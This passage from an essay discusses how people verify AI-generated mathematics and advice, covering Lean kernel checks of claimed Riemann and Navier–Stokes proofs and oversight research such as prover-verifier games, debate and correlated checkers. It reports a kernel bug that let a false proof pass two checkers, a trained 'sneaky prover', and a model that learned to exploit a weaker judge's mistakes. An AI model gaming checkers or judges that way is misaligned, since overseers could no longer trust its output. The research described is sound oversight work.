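In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them all again in a separate run. Rubinstein also listed the axioms the results depend on, which would show whether a theorem had been assumed instead of proved. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a kernel written by a different programmer, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the results and found no errors.

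Andrew Sutherland ran similar checks at MIT. According to his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), nanoda checked the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes. But such checks can require equipment that few people have. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't confirm anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

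On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a roughly 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It proves exactly the same statements as the earlier proof in less than a two-hundredth of the length. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had also passed every check, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the hypothesis was true while still trying to work out why.

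### What people still have to read

People can rely on a proof without reading it, as long as someone reads the statement and the definitions it uses. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the exceptions the statement would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2. The statement was also written long before there was a proof, so it could not have been tailored to fit one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it.

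People can easily write a formal statement that doesn't mean what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but isn't, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. The table compares his version with the real theorem and with a version that contains a different mistake.

| Formal statement, in words | What it amounts to | Can anyone prove it? |
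|---|---|---|
| For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | False, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | No |
| For all positive a and b and every n ≥ 3, there is a positive c with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | Trivially true, because c = 1 always works | Yes, in a line or two |
| For all positive a, b and c and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes, with great difficulty |

Buzzard's mistake does little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof and the author will eventually discover the problem. The second mistake is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement, and somebody who read only the theorem's name would believe a machine had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

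A program called Comparator guards against part of this danger. The person who wants a result writes the statement and leaves a gap for the proof, and Comparator checks whether a submission fills the gap without altering the statement. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives the example of a challenge to supply a number called "large" and prove that it is greater than 37. The submitted solution, 38, is valid. If the person wanted a number in the millions, the mistake is in how they wrote the challenge.

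For some theorems, even the statement is too long to read comfortably. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In a machine-made proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 AI-written lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof exists. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a definition that accidentally leaves out one of the groups, because the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, since a longer list is easier to prove complete.

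Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the result people care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture of Lech's that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Formal checking would still have been useful for the papers without Lean code, since the authors have retracted three of those because of a sign error.

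The same problem arises when people use Lean to prove that software works. The post *log who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in a program with such a proof. The search found two, both outside what the proof covered. One left the program open to a kind of attack that nobody had specified it should withstand, and the other was in the underlying software that runs Lean programs.

### Does formal checking only move the trust elsewhere?

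Sceptics can object that someone who used to trust a mathematician now has to trust a kernel, a compiler and a definition, which may be no safer. In July 2026, for example, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel accepted it because a check was missing. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the same bug could have been used to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis.

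Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, is pessimistic about independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares using an extra checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case yours breaks down, then finding that the spare won't start either.

The details are more encouraging than Paulson's comparison suggests. De Moura, who created Lean, explains that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The proof's author had used a week-old version of nanoda, and its bug had since been fixed. An AI system specialised in security then found several more errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. So a second checker does help, although less than a simple calculation would suggest. If two checkers each wrongly accepted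 one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million. But that calculation doesn't hold for a solver that searches for weaknesses, because it looks for the proofs that get past both. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked to.

Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that translates it into machine instructions or in the software that runs it. Breitner therefore had the kernel translated into a second programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same procedure, because the same fault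 is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. The approach is partly circular, since Lean's original kernel checked con-leche's proof, but a mistake would now have to get through that kernel twice, first in the proof about con-leche and then in the proof at issue.

Trust has moved from authors to the kernels that check Lean proofs, which is an improvement. Readers have to judge each author's reputation separately, and a good reputation is little help in spotting the one proof in a hundred that a good mathematician gets wrong. Every Lean proof passes through the same few kernels, so thousands of users have a reason to look for faults in them, and each repair benefits everyone. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan reporting the Collatz bug.

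Checking a proof also doesn't depend on who wrote it. Slides that introduced Lean in 2023 include the line "You don't need to trust me to use my proofs." An Anthropic employee released the Riemann proof, and Anthropic's Claude helped to find it. Claude also wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude's help. If these were all opinions, their agreement would count for little, since solvers with so much in common may share their mistakes. But the proof and the checkers are public, so a suspicious reader can run nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, or one of the 36 checkers that Breitner counts in a public collection, or write another.

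The reply does not extend to the statement being proved. If an AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, as happened with the classification of finite simple groups, a person has to read the definitions or trust the system. The Riemann proof was easier to accept because people had already written and vetted its statement.

### Testing in a laboratory

Many useful answers are not theorems, and people check them by seeing what happens. Even a proof can be tested this way. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, tested a difficult proof that certain disordered chains of quantum particles do not conduct heat normally. The proof builds a series of transformations, and the steps must keep working often enough in long chains. They carried out the steps numerically on random chains of up to 32 particles. The failure rate fell quickly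 from one step to the next, as the argument requires. In the most favourable conditions they tested, the steps all succeeded between a million and ten million times as often as the proof guarantees.

This doesn't prove anything about longer chains, where new kinds of failure might appear. But a mistake in the formal statement would probably differ from one in the simulation, so agreement between them is some evidence that both are correct. Scardicchio and Sondhi suggest that such tests could become important for AI-generated proofs, including those a computer has formally checked.

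A new protein usually comes with no proof to check. Suppose an AI system designs a batch of proteins to bind to a chosen target, and 11 per cent of them do.

To test a design, a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it sticks to the target. Nobody needs to know why the AI system chose the design. At this success rate, the laboratory can expect about one in nine designs to work, and if the designs succeed or fail independently, 20 of them give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance would be much lower if all the designs rested on the same mistaken idea. The laboratory also pays for every failure, a cost that Hong and Page's model leaves out.

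A laboratory test is more likely to give a wrong result than a multiplication, which almost never does. How much this matters depends on the solver. Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of the proteins that bind and mistakenly passes 5 per cent of those that don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 designs.

| Designs that really bind | Correct passes | Mistaken passes | Share of passes that are mistaken |
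|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | about 105 | about 45 | 30% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 50 | 84% |

The same test is fairly useful for checking a good designer's proteins but nearly useless for checking a poor designer's. Repeating the test helps if its errors are random, but not if a protein passes because it sticks to almost everything, including the equipment. To catch that, the laboratory would need a different test, such as one with an unrelated protein in place of the target.

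Even a correct positive result from a binding test shows only that the protein binds the target under laboratory conditions. The protein may also bind other things in the body, have no useful effect on the target, break down too quickly to matter, or provoke an immune reaction. A company developing a medicine has to test each of these possibilities separately, and finding out whether the medicine helps patients without harming them can take years. The binding result is also poor evidence that the AI system's stated reasons for the design were right, because a design can work for a reason nobody had in mind.

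## What can be done when no cheap check exists?

A clinical trial is slow and expensive, but it ends with a result. People would like a machine's help with many questions that have no such test, or whose test gives a result too late to use. Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to build a barrier against a flood that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The system replies with sixty pages on river levels, building costs and local politics, and advises against the barrier. Even if the advice is bad, there is a 74 per cent chance that no such flood will happen in the next thirty years. If one does, that doesn't prove the advice was bad either, because not building could still have been the sensible choice given the odds.

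Forecasts are easier to check because their outcomes eventually become known, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. It takes about 150 resolved questions to tell whether the events a forecaster rates at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time or only 70 per cent. With policies and strategies, nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples of tasks without an answer key, including summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that many tasks have fuzzy or subjective descriptions, so a person has to judge the result.

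The town council therefore has to judge sixty pages of argument or trust the system that wrote them.

### Training for legibility

Developers can train a machine to write answers that a weaker judge finds easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

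The researchers then set up a prover-verifier game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they used the known answers to train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They used the sneaky solutions to help train the next round's verifier.

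Ideally, the helpful prover would always be correct and the verifier would always accept its solutions (completeness), and no sneaky prover of the same kind could get a wrong solution accepted (soundness). Real models only approximate these properties, but the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors. Contractors also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the model's original ones, although the model now solved many more problems.

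The model trained for legibility still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second, a gap known as the legibility tax. The training also produces a "sneaky prover", a model that is good at making subtle mistakes. Contractors became worse at spotting its errors as the rounds went on, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

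Kim and Lee try to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train the first, the solver, only for correctness, then freeze it. The second, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. It loses reward for changing the answer, and for being convincing when the solver's answer is wrong. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 56.9 per cent, compared with the solver's 57.0. Their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3 per cent, but they suspect this was partly because its prover had no room to work out a solution before writing it up. The experiment shows that rewriting can leave accuracy almost unchanged, but it gives much less evidence about whether rewriting helps human readers, because Kim and Lee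 didn't test the translations on people.

One advantage of a translator is that an alien solver can search by any method, as long as the translator can turn the result into an argument that people can follow. But both games need known answers during training, and the flood plan has no known answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on checkable problems will carry over to uncheckable ones, but they didn't test this. Their game also worked badly when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check the solutions at all, and people may one day be in the same position.

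### Judging one objection at a time

In the method of Marro and colleagues, people rule only on disputed points. A council member, for example, might just have to decide whether page 31 misquotes the census. The model that sets a question also criticises another model's answer, and it has to supply a witness, which is something a judge can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a failed calculation. It can also object that the answer omits steps a reader would need, so the answering model can't protect a weak argument by making it obscure.

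The two models can argue about the objection for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes, and if the vote isn't unanimous, people decide. An answer counts as correct if no objection succeeds. Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, and the human judging took about 90 hours. The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three mathematics competitions. When GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight, took over the judging, the ranking hardly changed. But the human judges all had advanced degrees and could use language models, so this wasn't a test of unaided laypeople.

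In about 4 per cent of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one wrong answer had survived. The figure was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 per cent for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take this difference as a sign that fewer errors will get through as models improve. It could also mean that leading models make the same mistakes, in which case their wrong answers wouldn't contradict each other and their criticisms wouldn't expose the errors.

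The method needs errors that someone can point to, and Marro and colleagues leave open whether it would work for policy analysis. A critic could show the council that the flood plan adds up its costs wrongly, but could not show in the same way that it underestimates how angry residents will be in ten years.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a long piece of software. One AI, the critic, alleges that a function returns a wrong value. The other traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which depends on a library. They end up disagreeing about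 which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

Debate has helped people a little. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so guessing on the second choice would have produced about half of its gain. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which is too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. Weighted votes by several judges were more accurate, at 65.3 per cent. Accuracies of 57.6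 and 65.3 per cent correspond to selector qualities of about 0.15 and 0.31.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could be chance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that an argument's style also shifted people's verdicts, whichever side was right.

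Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model approved its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, and accuracy held up as training continued. Training with the real answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic needed a word limit, since without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers could see the fall in accuracy only because they had an answer key, and with flood plans, which have none, they would have seen only the rising approval.

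### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report a more basic problem from experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the mistake.

They illustrate it with factoring. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the judge checks a range at random, it will almost certainly contain no factors.

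A judge who distrusts arguments like this one may also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments with hidden flaws for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments looked much like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and its opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees the same thing whether the argument is honest or flawed.

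Barnes and Christiano note that experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that they can't turn into a short argument for a layperson. They have to construct a longer argument with a different structure, and may be unable to find a mistake in it themselves. A machine with alien cognition would presumably have to do this more often, because its concepts are less familiar to people. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no supporting argument short or robust enough for debate to verify.

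### Putting a number on doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error, and the stakes rise with each round.

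Suppose the prover is dishonest and one of its ten claims is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. The prover therefore gains nothing on average, even though the estimator doesn't know which claim is false.

If the estimator wrongly denies an honest prover's conclusion, it must give some true claim too low a probability. The prover can win by following that claim down to a point where a person can see that it is true, which earns the largest reward. But this fails if the estimator can spread small doubts across many steps. If an argument needs all of its hundred steps, 1 per cent of doubt about each can be enough to deny the conclusion, and no single estimate is wrong enough to be worth challenging.

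The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of misjudging each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each study creates at most a 4 per cent chance of changing the conclusion. For the hundred-step argument, ρ is 100, so a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each step can leave no confidence in the conclusion.

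Even for stable arguments, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, that is about one part in four thousand. The smaller the reward, the more computing the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover's winnings below it. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, but three of the paper's authors have since corrected it.

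The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but discards some good arguments. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praises the mathematics but says the method doesn't solve the original examples, because the difficulty was always recognising which long arguments are good. The method would probably suit the part of the flood plan that rests on several independent estimates of the water level, provided people can tell whether the estimates are independent. It would be much less suitable for a chain of political predictions.

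In the same discussion, Irving explains that the theory assumes both sides have similar knowledge and abilities. If the prover were a very different or much stronger model, it could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. So a company that wanted to use debate to check the proposals of an alien system would need a second system that was alien in the same way.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify. This may make persuasion matter less, but it works only if such a point exists.

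### Checkers with the same blind spots

The council could ask another AI system to check the plan, but a checker adds little if it overlooks the same things as the solver. Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and that neither of two checkers ever rejects a right answer. Checker A shares a blind spot with the solver that hides 100 of the errors, and it catches 80 per cent of the other errors on each pass. Checker B has no blind spot and catches a random 40 per cent of the remaining errors on each pass.

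| Number of passes | Errors left by checker A | Errors left by checker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 104 | 72 |
| 3 | 101 | 43 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

The two look equally good after one pass. After ten, A has approved 900 answers ten times each, and one in nine of them is wrong. A reader who knew only that an answer had passed ten checks would probably be far too confident in it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a similar limit on repeated checks by one model or by models that share blind spots. It recommends a checker that comes from another model family or uses different evidence.

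Experiments suggest that real checkers behave partly like A. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as checkers and found that the leading reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even when its source was hidden. A checker from another company is therefore a better choice, but it isn't independent, because models from different companies also share many errors.

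Checking also gets harder as solvers improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers miss more of stronger models' errors, since these models make fewer obvious slips such as contradicting themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a similar result from four oversight games, in which supervisors succeeded less often as the system they supervised grew stronger.

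For the flood plan, different evidence may be more useful than a different model. If the models were all given the same faulty survey, they would all make the same error, which an engineer can find by measuring the river again.

### Trusting the record

People rely on thermometers and pilots without understanding how they work, because both have good records. Reliabilism, the philosophical theory behind this, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the theory to computer simulations, which are too complex for anyone to follow in full. The paper names four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

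The council could use all four on the part of the plan that predicts river levels. Engineers could compare its predictions with past floods, change its assumptions slightly to see whether the results hold, look up how similar models have performed elsewhere and ask a hydrologist. They would have little to compare the part about local politics with.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends this view to algorithms in general and defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. How often the outputs are true depends on the questions. A system that answers 300 questions without a mistake probably has an error rate below 1 per cent on questions of that kind, but this result doesn't establish its error rate on other kinds. Similarly, success on one of Hong and Page's random circles was a poor predictor of success on the next.

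Success on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones, because developers can reward a model for being right only where they have the answers. Elsewhere they have to reward it for satisfying a judge, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how large the gap between satisfying a judge and being right can be. A strong system's record on checkable questions may also look better than it should if it counts only the errors that checkers found.

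In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau is more optimistic. He thinks experience with current models gives good reason to expect that skill on verifiable problems will carry over usefully to problems that are harder to check, and that the open question is how much effort it takes to make this more reliable. That seems plausible for a flood plan, which needs much of the same reasoning as problems with known answers. The council could test it by asking the system about similar decisions that other towns made long ago, as long as the system hadn't already seen how they turned out. The sample would still be small, but the cases would be relevant to the council's decision.

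### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under their strict definitions of those terms.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The system never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know" |
| Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate |
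| Human-level | The system has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution |

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s. Let A be a system that examines programs and reports whether they always stop. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. G runs forever if A reports that G always stops, and stops at once if A reports anything else.

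If A is accurate, it can't answer that G always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. A must therefore give another answer, and so G stops. People who assume that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G stops. A can never give that answer, so it isn't human-level. This simple version assumes that A always finishes, but the full proof doesn't.

The person in this story isn't cleverer than the machine. Consider the sentence "Ana will never say this sentence." If Ana never says anything false, she can't say it, so it is true, and Ben can say so. Ben's only advantage is that the sentence isn't about him. John Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's work to argue that human minds can do what no machine can, but Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim this. The person's proof also depends on trusting that A is accurate. If it isn't, the proof fails, and G may run forever.

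People can build a new system that handles G correctly, but someone can then write a similar program about the new system. Letting the system give probabilities does not help much either. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that even if these estimates need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth, a system that always finishes must abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99 per cent of the time.

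The theorem implies little about the flood plan or most other uses of AI. It concerns the worst case and leaves open how many useful problems an accurate and trusted system could solve. The town would also accept a system that was occasionally wrong, which the strict definition of accuracy rules out. The theorem matters more for AI systems that check software, because some of that software may call the same systems. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. An accurate and trusted checker must sometimes refuse to certify a program that people can prove is harmless, so its refusal alone is not evidence of danger.

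## What is missing when an answer is verified but not understood?

After Appel and Haken's computer checked the last configuration in the proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had good evidence that the theorem was true, but none of them had followed the whole argument. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what the word "proof" meant. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and see that it holds. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

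Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martians. A brilliant mathematician named Simon gives ordinary proofs for years, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down, though he has checked them himself. The other Martians know how good he is and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought people were doing the same kind of thing when they accepted a computer's report, even if they had good reasons to rely on computers.

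Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out whether they have one, and isn't part of what makes it a proof. If a more patient reader could survey an argument that no one else could, the argument itself would be no different. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs rely on experience too, since anyone who does a long multiplication in a proof trusts that they did it correctly. According to Gamburd, Haken distinguished at a 1978 congress between the proof, a finite list of elementary steps, and the demonstration that a human being reads.

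These replies answer the worry about certainty fairly well. They are stronger now that a doubter can run a second, independent proof checker, which the Martians could not do with Simon. But surveying a proof also gave people a chance to see why the theorem was true, and none of the replies explains how people would learn that from a computer's report.

### Opaque to whom, and for how long?

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know, at that time, everything in the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this because of the kind of being they are. The first kind of opacity depends on the person and the date, so a proof that is opaque to everyone in September can be opaque to fewer people by November.

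*Truth Without Comprehension* describes a 2016 computer proof that will probably stay opaque. It shows that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, and that this is impossible from 7,825 on. The proof's certificate takes up about 200 terabytes and keeps a computing cluster busy for two days. A person reading a thousand characters a minute without sleeping would need some 380,000 years to read it.

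People may not be missing anything here. Results in proof theory show that some true statements cannot be proved much more briefly within a given system, and the colouring may fail at 7,825 simply because every case fails. If so, there is no insight for a reader to find. *Truth Without Comprehension* nonetheless proposes requiring every proof to have at least one simplified version that a given reader can check with limited effort and that stays close enough in meaning to the original. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of closeness and that some proofs may have no such version.

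### What people learned by checking

Before proof assistants, a referee had to follow a proof to know whether it held, and in doing so learned which steps were essential and perhaps why the author had avoided an easier-looking route. Gamburd argues that certainty and understanding coincided for three centuries because the only way to make a statement certain was to show it to a human mind. The proof assistant Lean can now provide certainty without a person following the proof. Understanding the proof then becomes a separate task that somebody has to want to do and somebody else has to fund.

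Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* about tacit knowing, the kind of skill people use to recognise a face without being able to say how. They point out that a proof checker examines only the finished product. Whatever led the machine to prefer one path to another stays in its learned weights, where nobody can practise it. They call the result "verified but rootless" because people can check it but find it hard to teach or extend. Much of the essay models tacit knowledge on a memory design sold by the company that employs two of the authors. That part is speculative, but the worry about checking doesn't depend on it.

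An answer that is verified but not understood might not help with similar problems. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, notes that anyone can verify by addition that the numbers from 1 to 100 make 5,050. Writing the list forwards and then backwards underneath gives a hundred columns that each add up to 101, and half of their 10,100 total is 5,050. Adding the numbers one by one is just as certain, but it doesn't help with the numbers from 1 to 1,000, while the pairing method immediately gives 500,500.

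Chuma and colleagues report that Terence Tao sees mathematical results arriving from people who prompted an AI system and can't answer questions about what it found. These results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than a solution normally would. This is one well-placed observer's impression, not a measurement. Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, wrote on Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem." Park fears that administrators will decide they no longer need to pay for human comprehension, and proposes funded "comprehension residencies" whose holders would produce explanations instead of theorems.

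One objection is that mathematicians have always used theorems they never checked themselves. Gamburd answers that such a theorem is like a promissory note, because anyone with enough training could read the proof. A proof that nobody could ever read would have to be taken on faith. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 has turned out to be readable, though reading it has taken a good deal of work.

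### The blow-up proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem comes in four versions. In two, the task is to prove that a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly. In the other two, it is to prove that smooth flow can break down even if any outside force is smooth. Each pair has one version for unbounded space and one for space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of the two breakdown versions. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem briefly. For any positive viscosity, some smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time 1 while its energy stays finite.

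That settles the problem as the institute posed it. Whether a fluid can blow up with no external force on it is still open, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that this is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

OpenAI gave the different versions to separate groups of agents, and staff used another program to pass useful ideas between the groups. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong and hardly any had learned from it. James Maynard of Oxford said extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

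The Lean check also helps a reader of the 166 pages less than it may seem to. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows with a simple case that an AI system can turn an incorrect written proof into a valid formal one. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. Asked to put that argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

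Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. To control the first m derivatives of a certain function, one written lemma requires m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 and reaches its bound by a different calculation. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the final theorem, which is proved whether or not the written lemma is true. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the lemma is false, only that Lean has not checked it. But the lemma belongs to the part of the proof that people would learn from, and a mathematician who wants to use it for another problem has to check it first.

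### Turning it into human mathematics

Gamburd knew of nobody who had read the whole proof, but others soon began to work through it. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and its companion, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), set out to give a readable account of the construction and claim no original mathematics. Together they run to more than 280 pages, so the explanation is much longer than the original. (The later Riemann proof shrank a great deal within days, but not into something a person could take in.)

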